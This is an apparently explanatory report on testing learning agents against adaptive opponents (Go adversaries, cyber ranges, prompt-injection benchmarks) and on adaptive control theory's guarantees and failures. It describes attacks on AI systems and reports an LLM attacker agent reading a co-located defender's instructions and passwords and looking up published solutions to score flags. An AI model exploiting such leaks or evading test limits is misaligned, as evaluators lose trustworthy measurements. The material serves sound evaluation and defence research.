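Rating systems such as Elo give each player one number and predict results from the difference between those numbers. Counting a draw as half a win, "always rock" scores 85% against the pool above and "always paper" scores 15%. Ratings based on those games would predict that rock usually beats paper, but rock loses every game to paper. More games against the same pool would make this prediction more precise but no less wrong. If the pool instead played rock 80% of the time, and paper and scissors 10% each, paper would score 85% and rock 50%.

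Wang and colleagues found such a cycle involving one of the strongest Go players in the world, although they cite earlier work arguing that games like Go become less cyclic as skill increases. KataGo, the best publicly available Go program at the time, beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Amateurs beat the program that Wang and colleagues trained, and that program beats KataGo. A single rating per player cannot represent this cycle, and KataGo's most dangerous opponent would rank near the bottom if it were rated against human players.

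### Wrestling robots

*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RoboSumo, an early attempt to build adaptation into the test. Two simulated robots with legs try to push each other out of a ring or make the other's body touch the ground. In an *iterated adaptation game*, the same two robots meet for many rounds, and both may update their policies between rounds.

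The researchers compared several ways of adapting. *Tracking* continues ordinary training during the match. *Meta-learning* prepares an agent beforehand so that a few small updates, based on recent rounds, produce a policy suited to the opponent's next version. Some agents didn't adapt at all, and others relied on a network with a memory of earlier play.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained three opponents in advance and saved a copy after every stage of training. Each round used the next saved version, so every agent faced the same sequence of improving opponents. Each version had practised for 90 more episodes than the last, while the agent had only three episodes per round to learn from. In most pairings, the meta-learning agents raised their win rates within about 100 episodes, while the others often got worse.

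Agents that used tracking also learned to compete when they had more than 50 episodes per round, but the meta-learning agents gained almost nothing from the extra experience. The result of comparing learning methods therefore depends on how much experience an agent gets before its opponent changes.

The saved opponents would have improved in the same way whatever the agent did, so they were oblivious, as defined in the previous section. The test measured how well agents adapted to a changing opponent, which is easier than resisting an opponent that has studied them. Al-Shedivat and colleagues also ran 1,000 matches among 105 agents that adapted to each other over 100 rounds. The meta-learning agents had the highest ratings for each type of robot and network. But these were again single-number ratings within a fixed pool, and no agent in it had trained specifically to beat a meta-learner.

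### Attacking and defending Go programs

Wang and colleagues did train opponents for that purpose. Their *adversary* program started from a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. While planning, it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it had no access to the network's weights.

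The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary found a different weakness, in how KataGo evaluates large groups of stones that form a ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of games against the unpatched KataGo with 10 million search steps per move.

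In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions like those in the attack. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against the current program and training the program against that adversary. The third was to build a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the vulnerability.

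The first two defences worked well against the attacks they were built for. The original adversary never beat the program trained on attack positions, and after nine rounds the other program beat all the earlier adversaries in the series. The researchers then trained or fine-tuned adversaries against each finished defence:

| Defence | Adversary | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
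| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 | New type of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 | Variant of the ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
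| Vision transformer | Variant of the ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds also show that a failed attack can be misleading. Three of the intermediate programs looked safer than the rest because the adversaries trained against them did poorly. But the last adversary beat all three, even when the programs searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training and that the three programs were no more robust than the final program.

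The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary reached an 81% win rate with less than 5% of the defender's compute, but when the defender used 4,096 search steps, the adversary's win rate stayed at 4% after 1,401 days of computing on one graphics processor. Blocking a known attack also took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as blocking them, which limited how many attacks the program could train on.

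All these Go programs were frozen while the adversaries trained against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that kept updating might do better. But further learning can also worsen performance, as *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found in small games where an adversary removed some of a player's available actions. In Leduc, a simplified form of poker, a normally trained player's loss was more than four times as large when it continued training under these restrictions as when it faced them only at test time. An opponent can also try to steer what a player learns.

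### Scripted attackers in cyber defence

Cyber defence is one of the main areas where researchers now test agents against active opponents, but many of the tests still use scripted attackers. In CAGE Challenge 2, a competition in a simulated computer network, organisers scored each defending agent against three scripted attackers. One was given the network's layout, one had to explore, and one did nothing.

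*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines two of the best entries. The winner spent about 56% of its moves on a command that removes an intruder from a machine only if the intruder has limited access. Fewer than one in a hundred of those attempts were on a machine where the command could work. This problem could not be seen from the winning score, and a less predictable attacker might have taken advantage of the wasted moves.

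Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, tested two types of agent in the same simulator by changing the network halfway through an episode. One type, which the winning team used, reads the network as a fixed list of machines. The other reads it as a graph of connections. The list-based agent's loss per step rose from 0.47 just before the change to 2.78 25 steps later, close to the maximum of 3. The graph-based agent's loss rose from 0.71 to 1.31. Ramamurthy and Dhir call this degradation minimal, although the loss nearly doubled and the agent had trained on the new network.

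Against the attacker that knew the layout, changing the order of the machines in the list increased the list-based agent's total loss from 13 to 699. The graph-based agent's total loss was 42 in either order. An evaluator who tested only the original order would have chosen the list-based agent. Ramamurthy and Dhir also trained their agent against one scripted attacker and tested it against the other. It coped reasonably well, but a test with only two scripts is little evidence of how it would do against an attacker designed to beat it.

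Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, moved from simulation to a *cyber range*, a practice network of working machines. The range had 37 virtual machines and simulated employees who sent emails and opened files. An automated tool attacked it for two hours using one of two strategies. The "guided" attacker stayed near the fastest path to its target, while the "exploratory" attacker chose machines more randomly.

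The defender could shut machines down or cut them off from other parts of the network. Its score combined the harm from the attack with the cost of making machines unavailable. These are the average total costs with simulated employees present, so lower is better:

| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
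| Trained agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false and missing alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Experienced humans | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Across 134 episodes with automated defenders, the choice of attacker affected the scores more than the presence of employees or small changes to the network did. Doing nothing was the best automated strategy against the guided attacker, while the agent trained with imperfect alerts did best against the exploratory one. A test that mostly used guided attackers would therefore have favoured having no automated defence. The human defenders did well because they reacted to fewer false alarms, but only five took part, three against one attacker and two against the other.

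### Ranges with active defenders

Tests of attacking agents have the opposite gap, since most ranges contain no defender. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 result, in which two OpenAI models compromised its hardest range, involved no active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared the same networks with and without defenders based on language models. The attacking agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its goal on two of the networks was to collect *flags*, pieces of data planted on the machines.

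Without a defender, the attacker took all 6 flags in a six-machine network and 20 of 30 in a thirty-machine network. A defender on a single machine reduced this to 4 of 6 in the small network, but made little difference in the large one, where the attacker took 18 to 21 flags depending on the defender's position. With a defender on every machine, or one defender in charge of all of them, the attacker took none in either network.

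The study's success measure can overstate a defender's effect, because it counts every flag the attacker didn't take as a success for the defender. A defender that left the attacker's total unchanged at 20 of 30 flags therefore has a success rate of 33%, although it prevented nothing. In the large network, the defenders that stopped the attacker completely did so by making every server unreachable. The flag count doesn't penalise this, but Nyberg and colleagues' cost measure would have.

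Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more realistic networks from a company that runs military exercises. The defenders had administrator access, full knowledge of the network and a 30-minute head start. In an office network with no defender, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about four hours. Against a defender also based on Opus 4.6, the attacker took over 6 machines in about twelve hours and still gained control of the central account system. The defender had changed the important passwords but left them readable in the monitoring logs.

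In the other network, modelled on a hospital and a government agency, the attacker took 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. This comparison exaggerates the defender's effect, because the undefended total came from five sessions lasting about 48 hours altogether, while the defended run lasted just under seven hours. In the first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, the attacker took only three machines.

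The attacker also took no machines in this network when the defender was a smaller model made by the researchers' own company, but strong passwords and other existing protections had stopped it. The model had put its blocking rules on the wrong machine and was watching the wrong part of the network. In the office network, which lacked such protections, the same model locked itself out and the attacker again took 11 machines. Each defender had only one run in each of these two networks, so another run could have ended differently.

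### Describing the opponent

A score against an opponent means little without a description of that opponent. The tests above differ in what it knew, what resources it had, whether it adapted to the agent, and whether the agent could adapt in return:

| Test | What the opponent knew | Opponent's budget | Did it adapt to the agent? | Did the agent adapt during the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboSumo, saved opponents | Nothing about the agent | 90 practice episodes per version | No | Yes, with 3 to 90 episodes per round |
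| Go, original ring attack | KataGo's output for any position | Under 14% of KataGo's training compute | Yes, through training | No |
| CAGE Challenge 2 | The network's layout, for one script | Up to 100 steps | No | No |
| Range with 37 machines | Which machines to ignore, if guided | Two hours | No retraining | No |
| Ranges with active defenders | An entry point | One hour, or no fixed limit | Yes, within a session | Yes, within a session |

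*Knowledge* includes anything the opponent found by accident. In an early run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker and defender shared a machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which included passwords. In another test, the attacker looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 of its 19 flags. An evaluator who missed either incident would have overestimated the attacker's skill.

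The opponent's *budget* should cover both preparation and the test, since an opponent may train for months and then need only seconds per move. The report should also state the agent's own budget. For example, the adversary that won 81% of games against a Go program using 512 search steps would look harmless to someone who tested the program only at 4,096.

In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of adaptive attack. An *adapted* attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and then left fixed. A *self-adaptive* attack also changes its methods during the test, based on how the target responds. In their experiments on image classifiers, self-adaptive attacks got past a leading defence without seeing any of the refusals by which an attacker can normally recognise it. The researchers argue that defences should also be able to adapt during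 the test, because a fixed defence gives a self-adaptive attacker time to learn its rules.

The order of moves matters when both sides can adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. The benchmark searches for new attacks on whatever defence is in place, so the attacker always moves last. Training a detector on the attacks it finds doesn't guarantee protection, because the search can start again against the retrained detector. The strongest defences it tested restricted which sources the agent could use for the details of its actions, instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

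The same defence could score much better in a test where the defender moves last. Neither order is always right. A company that updates its system once a year gives attackers a long time to respond, while one that watches for attacks and updates daily may often move last.

### Cost and likelihood

One objection to worst-case testing is that it ignores how much effort an attack takes and how likely anybody is to try it. If the rock-paper-scissors pool never adapts, choosing the unexploitable policy gives up 0.7 per round with no benefit. If instead a share $p$ of rounds is against an opponent that always finds the best reply, "always rock" averages $0.7(1-p)-p$, which is above zero until $p$ reaches about 41%. Someone who expects few such opponents could reasonably accept a very exploitable policy.

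One of Tseng and colleagues' definitions of robustness addresses the point about compute by measuring how much is needed to train an adversary that wins. This gives a curve of win rate against compute, which an evaluator can compare with the amount a real attacker might use. The curve is still a lower bound on what an attacker can do, since a better training method could find the same weakness with less compute.

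Likelihood is harder to include because it depends on the agent and on what others have already discovered. An attack may be rare only because nobody has found it or because the target isn't yet worth attacking. Once someone finds an attack, others can also learn it with much less effort. Wang and colleagues' adversary needed a great deal of training, but human experts learned its method and used it to beat Go programs without a computer's help. If an attack spread this way, the share $p$ in the calculation above would rise quickly, so past frequency is a poor guide to future likelihood.

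Average and worst-case results are better reported separately, with the assumptions used to combine them. *AutoDojo* reports single runs, on the grounds that one success is enough to show what an attacker can do. One success proves that a weakness exists, but estimating expected harm also requires a success rate.

Nyberg and colleagues report attack and defence costs separately, so readers can weight them by their own priorities. Against the guided attacker, with employees present, the best trained agent would beat doing nothing only if harm from the attack counted about 3.4 times as much. The agent would still beat doing nothing against the exploratory attacker if that harm counted a quarter less.

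## What adaptive control theory guarantees

Adaptive control theory offers proofs that cover every plant in a class, whereas a test against one opponent provides little evidence about opponents of a different kind. The proofs hold while the controller is still learning how its own plant responds. They are among the strongest results available for any learning system, but they leave out some of what an evaluator wants to know, and they rest on assumptions that may fail in practice.

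### Three ways to control an unknown plant

A very simple plant is enough to show the problem:

$$x' = ax + u$$

Here $x$ is the deviation from a target, such as the angle between an aircraft's nose and its intended direction. Its rate of change is $x'$, and $u$ is the controller's command. The constant $a$ describes how the plant behaves without control. If $a$ is positive, an uncorrected deviation grows exponentially. Suppose the controller corrects in proportion to the deviation, so that $u=-kx$ for some gain $k$. The equation becomes $x'=(a-k)x$, and the deviation shrinks only if $k$ is greater than $a$.

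Engineers developed adaptive control for plants whose $a$ is unknown or changes, as an aircraft's does with speed, altitude and remaining fuel. An older remedy, *robust control*, uses one fixed gain that works for a range of plants. If $a$ lies between −1 and 3, a gain of 4 makes every deviation shrink at a rate of at least 1. That gain is higher than most of those plants need, and it fails if $a$ is 5.

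*Gain scheduling* measures something related to $a$, such as airspeed, and looks up the gain in a table that engineers prepared in advance. This is an example of what Gaines called open-loop adaption. *Adaptive control* changes the gain in response to how the plant behaves, so it can cope with values of $a$ that nobody anticipated.

### The main adaptive schemes

In *model reference adaptive control*, the designer writes down a simulated plant that responds to commands as the real one should. The controller runs this reference model alongside the real plant and adjusts its own parameters according to the difference between them. For the plant above, let $r$ be the pilot's command and let the reference model be $x_m'=-x_m+r$. The controller uses $u=-kx+r$, which would make the plant match the model exactly if $k$ were $a+1$. Since $a$ is unknown, the controller starts from any gain and changes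 it at the rate

$$k'=(x-x_m)\,x$$

If $x$ is positive and above the model's value, for example, the gain rises and the correction gets stronger.

An early version from 1958, the MIT rule, moved the parameters in whichever direction reduced the squared error fastest. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, this could make the loop unstable, and researchers in the 1960s began to derive their update laws from stability proofs instead. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the modern method on a simulated system like a robot joint, whose damping suddenly falls to a hundredth of its previous value. The gains change rapidly, and the output keeps following its reference signal.

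A *self-tuning regulator* estimates a model of the plant and recalculates its commands from the latest estimate. Suppose that a house keeps a fraction $a$ of its warmth from one hour to the next, and each unit of heating adds $b$ degrees. If $y_t$ is the number of degrees above the outdoor temperature, then

$$y_{t+1}=a\,y_t+b\,u_t$$

The regulator fits estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ to the past temperatures and commands, often by least squares, updated as new data arrive. To reach a target $y^*$, it chooses $u_t=(y^*-\hat a y_t)/\hat b$, which would be the right command if the estimates were exact. Engineers call this *certainty equivalence*, because the regulator treats its estimates as if they were certain.

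### Stability and Lyapunov functions

A target state is *stable* if every run that starts close enough to it stays close. It is *asymptotically stable* if those runs also converge to it. No finite number of tests could establish either property, because there are infinitely many starting points.

The usual method of proof is to find a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number to every state of the system. The number is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it never increases as the system runs. Vernade and colleagues compare it to energy. A ball rolling in a bowl with friction can't climb higher than its current energy allows, and it eventually comes to rest at the bottom. An engineer can conclude this without calculating the ball's path. Vernade and colleagues describe finding a suitable function as hard work that takes skill and experience.

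The state of an adaptive control system includes the controller's learned parameters as well as the plant's state. This makes the system harder to analyze, even when the plant is simple. The command $-kx$ is now a product of two state variables, $k$ and $x$, so the combined system is nonlinear.

### A complete example

Suppose the pilot's command and the reference model both stay at zero, so the controller's only task is to bring $x$ back to zero. The model reference scheme then reduces to

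$$u=-kx,\qquad k'=x^2$$

One type of adaptive controller stabilises a plant without estimating its parameters. It raises the gain as long as there is any deviation and never lowers it. *Distributed adaptive stabilization* (2021) traces this type of controller to influential work by Byrnes and Willems.

To prove that it works, choose any positive number $c$ and define

$$V=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12(k-a-c)^2$$

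The first term measures the deviation. The second measures how far the gain is from $a+c$, a gain that would make deviations shrink at rate $c$. The rate of change of $V$ is

$$V'=x\,x'+(k-a-c)\,k'=(a-k)x^2+(k-a-c)x^2=-cx^2$$

The unknown $a$ cancels out. It appears in the proof, as does $c$, but the controller uses neither.

Since $V$ never increases, $x$ and $k$ stay bounded, whatever their starting values. And since $V$ can't fall below zero, the total of $cx^2$ over all time is at most the starting value of $V$. If $x$ kept returning to some fixed nonzero size, this total would be infinite, because $x$ can't change arbitrarily fast while $x$ and $k$ are bounded. Therefore $x$ goes to zero.

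Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, integrate the equations to find the path that $x$ and $k$ follow. If the gain starts at zero and the deviation at $x_0$, then

$$x^2+(k-a)^2=x_0^2+a^2$$

This is a circle. For positive $a$, the deviation is largest when $k$ reaches $a$, at $\sqrt{x_0^2+a^2}$, and the gain ends at $a+\sqrt{x_0^2+a^2}$. With $a=1$:

| Starting deviation | Largest deviation | Time of largest deviation | Final gain |
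|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 5.3 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.6 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.2 | 3.24 |

In every row, the deviation ends at zero, so the final performance is perfect, but the controller has not identified the plant. We cannot infer from a final gain of 2.41 that $a$ is 1, because the same gain would result if $a$ were 0 and the deviation started at 2.41. Lecture notes on adaptive control from the University of Illinois contain a nearly identical example, where the estimate also need not converge to the true value.

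The result also depends on the controller's history. Two identical controllers, one starting from a deviation of 1 and the other from 2, end up with different gains and will respond differently to the next push. Repeating a test on the same controller also gives a different result. If someone pushes the plant back to 1 after the first run, the deviation shrinks immediately instead of first growing to 1.41, and the gain rises to 2.73. An average of the two runs would not describe the controller's behavior in either one.

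Finally, a guarantee that the error goes to zero does not limit how large the error gets before then. A deviation that starts at 0.01 grows a hundredfold before the gain is large enough to shrink it, and someone who watched for only the first five units of time would see only growth. The circle limits the peak, but the limit depends on the unknown $a$. If the designer knows only that $a$ is at most 10, a deviation that starts at 1 could reach about 10.

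Regret shows the effect of not knowing $a$ more clearly. Since $k'=x^2$, the total squared deviation over a run equals the rise in the gain, which is 2.41 when $x$ starts at 1. If a designer who knew $a$ had fixed the gain at 2.41 from the beginning, the total would have been only 0.35. The regret from not knowing $a$ is therefore about 2.06, which a long-run average would not show.

### Persistent excitation

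A self-tuning regulator can also perform perfectly with a wrong model. Suppose the house keeps 80% of its temperature difference from outdoors each hour and each unit of heating adds half a degree, but the regulator's estimates are 60% and one degree. The target is 10 degrees above the outdoor temperature, and the house is already there. The regulator's model predicts that the house will keep 6 of those degrees, so the regulator applies 4 units of heating to add the other 4. In fact, the house keeps 8 degrees and the heating adds 2, which also makes 10. The prediction is exactly right every hour, so the regulator's estimates don't change.

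The error appears as soon as someone raises the target to 20 degrees. The regulator orders 14 units, and the house reaches only 15 degrees. With the correct estimates, the regulator would have ordered 24 units, and the house would have reached 20 degrees at once.

Control engineers describe the missing information using the *regressor*, $\phi$, the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters. In the house, it consists of the temperature and the command, $(10,4)$. The errors in the two estimates are $(0.2,-0.5)$, and their effect on the prediction is $0.2\times10-0.5\times4=0$. Holding the house at 20 degrees for a day would not reveal them, because the regressor would settle at $(20,8)$ and the errors would again cancel. The useful information comes from the change between the two temperatures.

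A bounded regressor is *persistently exciting* if there are positive numbers $T$ and $\alpha$ such that

$$\int_t^{t+T}\phi(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)^{\mathsf T}\,d\tau\;\ge\;\alpha I\qquad\text{for all } t\ge t_0$$

The condition means that for any unit vector $w$, the integral of $(\phi^{\mathsf T}w)^2$ over every window of length $T$ is at least $\alpha$, so no combination of parameter errors can stay hidden for longer than $T$. In discrete time, a sum replaces the integral. In the steady house, the combination $(0.2,-0.5)$ stays hidden indefinitely, so the condition fails.

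*Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard results for a common class of adaptive systems. The tracking error and the parameter errors stay bounded from any starting point, and the tracking error goes to zero if the regressor is bounded. With persistent excitation, the parameter errors also go to zero, so the controller learns the true parameters.

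Good control tends to remove the excitation that learning requires. In the worked example, the regressor is $x$ itself, and the total of $x^2$ over all time is 2.41. Persistent excitation would require at least $\alpha$ in every window forever, so the total would have to be infinite. Designers can keep the signals varied by changing the reference command, but Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that nobody can guarantee enough variation in a closed loop. They regard tracking's independence from this variation as an advantage, since the controller can behave safely before it has finished learning.

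*Composite Learning Adaptive Control without Excitation Condition* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits the parameter error into an excited and an unexcited part. The unexcited part has not yet affected the plant's behaviour. The controller reduces the excited part to zero and leaves the unexcited part unchanged.

This is why a quiet test can't show what an agent has learned. If part of the agent's error is never excited during the test, the score can't reflect that part, however long the test lasts. In the worked example, a controller at exactly $x=0$ issues a command of zero whatever its gain, so with $a=1$, gains of 0.5 and 2.41 look identical until something disturbs the plant. The deviation then grows at first under the lower gain and shrinks under the higher one.

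An evaluator can supply the missing variation by changing targets, loads or starting points during the test, but the agent also learns from these changes. Each push in the worked example permanently raises the gain, so it is better to push a copy of the agent than the original.

A brief period of variation can be enough if the controller stores its data. Shen and colleagues describe earlier methods that need *interval excitation*, meaning that the condition has to hold over only one window. In the house, the change of target provides two equations:

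$$10a+4b=10,\qquad 10a+14b=15$$

These give $a=0.8$ and $b=0.5$ exactly. With noisy measurements, estimating them would take more data. The stored data also describes the house as it was when the data was recorded, so if someone later leaves a window open, the old equations will give the wrong values.

### Probing and caution

In 1960, Feldbaum argued that a controller for an uncertain plant has to do two tasks at once, which he called *dual control*. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that it has to probe the plant to learn about it and act cautiously to keep it stable. Doing too much of either harms the other.

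The heat pump from earlier shows how caution alone can fail. Suppose the house is 8 degrees too cold, the walls leak no heat, and the pump is equally likely to be wired normally or backwards. The controller chooses each command to minimise the expected squared shortfall at the next step. If it does nothing, the squared shortfall stays at 64. A command to warm the house by 1 degree leaves a shortfall of either 7 or 9, for an average square of 65. The best command is zero. But doing nothing gives the controller no information about the wiring, so it makes the same choice at every step and the house stays cold for ever.

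A 1-degree probe adds 1 to the expected squared error on the first step, but it reveals how the pump is wired, so the controller can remove the whole shortfall on the second step. If the thermometer is too noisy to detect a 1-degree change, the controller needs a larger probe, and one of 4 degrees adds 16. A good dual controller has to weigh this added error against the value of the information, which depends on everything the controller might do later. This problem is so hard that most adaptive control aims first for stability, then for good estimates, and only then for optimal performance.

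Machine-learning researchers call the same conflict the exploration-exploitation trade-off. The bandit agent that checks a second arm every 100 steps is probing, and it gives up some reward to do so. Vernade and colleagues describe occasional random actions, a common way to explore in reinforcement learning, as a form of persistent excitation. A more selective approach is *optimism*, in which the agent favours actions that it has little data on and that might turn out well.

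A bad probe can do more lasting harm in a plant than in an ordinary bandit. In a bandit, the learner loses reward on one step and then has the same arms to choose from. In a plant, the probe changes the state the controller has to continue from, and the controller may be unable to recover from some states. Vernade and colleagues consider it an open problem to design efficient exploration that also guarantees stability and safety.

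### What the proofs assume

The designer of the worked example doesn't need to know $a$, but does need to know the plant's structure, including the direction in which a command acts. Suppose someone reverses the wiring, so that the plant becomes $x'=ax-u$. The same controller now makes every deviation grow, which raises the gain, which makes the deviation grow faster. With $a=1$, a starting deviation of 1 and a starting gain of 0, the solution is

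$$x=\frac{1}{1-t}$$

The deviation becomes infinite at time 1. If the gain were fixed at 2.41, the deviation would be about 30 then. A learning controller with a stability proof can therefore do far worse on the reversal test than a fixed-gain controller, because the proof covers only plants with the assumed sign.

According to the Illinois lecture notes, Morse conjectured in 1983 that no controller could stabilise such a plant without knowing the sign, and Nussbaum disproved this the same year. A controller based on Nussbaum's idea alternates between positive and negative gains of increasing size until one works. Annaswamy and Fradkov warn that some ways of relaxing the usual assumptions make the controller less robust because they rely on high gains.

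Larger plants need further assumptions. *A Unified Approach to High-Gain Adaptive Controllers* (2009) covers plants with any number of internal variables and several inputs and outputs. The plant must be linear and unchanging, and its inputs must satisfy a multidimensional version of the sign condition. It must also be *minimum phase*, which means that no internal variable can grow without limit while a controller holds the output at zero.

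Some plants are too unpredictable for any controller to stabilize. Suppose the deviation is now 10 and the next one will be $u+10^b$, where $u$ is the controller's command and $b$ is either 2 or 3. The plant will add either 100 or 1,000, so for any command, at least one value of $b$ leaves a deviation of 450 or more in magnitude. The proof in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (2026) opens with a similar argument about two plants that both fit all the observations so far. The controller cannot tell which one it faces, and after it acts, the next deviation comes from whichever plant gives the worse result.

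Many proofs also require *matched* uncertainty, meaning that the unknown effects act on the plant through the same channels as the commands. For example, a boat with one forward thruster can cancel an unknown headwind but not an unknown sideways current. Annaswamy and colleagues assume matched uncertainty and also that the controller can measure the full state. The unknown parameters have to enter linearly, as multipliers of known functions. Later methods relax some of these requirements for particular classes of plant.

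The worked example also puts no limit on the size of the command. The controller fails if $a$ is 1, the deviation starts at 1, and the command can't exceed 1 in size. Its gain starts at zero, so the deviation rises above 1, and even the largest command is then too weak to reverse the growth. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that if a plant is stable without control, adaptive controllers with limited commands can keep it bounded from any starting point. For other plants, the guarantee holds only from a restricted set of starting points.

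Finally, the proof assumes no outside disturbance, no delay and a constant $a$. If $a$ changes only once, the deviation still goes to zero, because the proof applies again from the new state. For example, if $a$ jumps from 1 to 3 when the gain is 2.41 and the deviation is 0.01, the deviation grows to 0.59 before it shrinks, and the gain settles at 3.59. But each jump can make the deviation grow again, so if the jumps never stop, the theorem no longer implies that the deviation goes to zero. Modified update laws can keep the errors bounded when the parameters vary, with a bound that depends on the size of the variation.

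## How adaptive controllers failed and how they are tested

Real plants have the disturbances and delays that the worked example in the previous section left out. These have caused adaptive controllers to fail in simulations and, in one case, with a pilot on board. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) argues that some engineers had good reason to distrust adaptive control, because the weaknesses of several methods were not apparent at first and usually appeared as unexpected instability.

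### The MIT rule

The MIT rule, which adjusts a parameter to reduce the squared error, can fail even on a simple plant. Suppose the plant's output $y$ obeys

$$y''+y'+y=b\,\theta\,r$$

where $r$ is the command, $\theta$ is the gain that the controller adjusts, and $b$ is unknown. The desired output $y_m$ obeys the same equation with $b\theta=1$. The rule is then

$$\theta'=-\gamma\,(y-y_m)\,y_m$$

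where $\gamma$ sets the speed of learning. If the command stays constant, $y_m$ settles at $r$, and the errors in the output and the gain die away only if

$$\gamma\,b\,r^2<1$$

With $b=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the controller settles when the command is 3 but oscillates more and more widely when the command is 4. Tests with commands of 3 or less would not reveal this, however many were run.

The square appears because a larger command increases both the error and the signal that multiplies it. The gain then changes so fast that it overshoots before the plant's output reflects the change. Anderson calls the failure of the MIT rule unpredictable, and in this example the designer can't calculate the limit without knowing $b$.

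One remedy is *normalisation*, which divides the update by a measure of the signal's size. Dividing by $1+y_m^2$ replaces $r^2$ in the condition with $r^2/(1+r^2)$, which is always below 1. With $\gamma=0.1$, the loop is then stable for every constant command if $b$ is at most 10.

### Bursting after quiet periods

A self-tuning regulator can fail after a long period in which nothing changes. The house from the previous section keeps 80% of its warmth each hour and gains half a degree per unit of heating. While the temperature is steady, the regulator can't distinguish these true values from any others that satisfy $10\hat a+4\hat b=10$.

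Regulators for changing plants usually discount old data. If this one discounts its data by 2% an hour, the last temperature change carries less than 1% of its original weight after ten days. Measurement noise can then move the estimates a long way along the line of values that fit. Combining the regulator's command with the real plant shows that each hour multiplies any deviation from the target by

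$$0.8-0.5\,\frac{\hat a}{\hat b}$$

With the true values, this factor is zero. If the estimates drift to $\hat a=0.92$ and $\hat b=0.2$, it is −1.5, so a deviation of a hundredth of a degree grows to more than a degree within 12 hours. The temperature swings supply the varied data that the regulator lacked, so it can relearn the true values, and the temperature settles again. Then the estimates start to drift once more. Engineers call these episodes *bursting*.

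A test may fall entirely between two bursts. This is more likely if the test starts just after a burst, because the regulator's estimates are then most accurate. The designer can prevent bursting by keeping old data when new data adds no information, or by making small changes to the target. These changes provide the persistent excitation described earlier, but they make the temperature less steady.

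### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several adaptive algorithms stable, on the assumption that the designer knew the plant's structure. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated a plant that broke this assumption slightly. The designer's model was $y'=-y+2u$. In the notation of control engineering, where $s$ stands for taking the rate of change, the real plant was

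$$y=\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u$$

The second fraction is the *unmodelled dynamics*, the behaviour that the designer's model leaves out. For slow signals, it acts like a delay of about 0.13 seconds. According to the designer's model, the correction $u=-Ky$ is safe for any positive gain $K$, and a higher gain only makes the plant respond faster. The real plant becomes unstable when $K$ exceeds about 17. (Anderson lists this as a separate kind of failure. A model fitted under one controller may be valid only for similar controllers, so a change that the model recommends can destabilise the plant.)

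At that limit, the plant oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half times a second. The lag at this frequency is long enough for each correction to arrive when it reinforces the error. Rohrs and colleagues ran the adaptive controller with different commands and disturbances:

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3+1.85\sin 16.1t$ | None | Unstable |
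| $0.3+2.0\sin 8t$ | None | Stable |
| 0.3 | $0.00000559\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable |
| 0.3 | $0.000008\sin 5t$ | Gain drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | Constant 0.000003 | Gain drifts until the loop is unstable |

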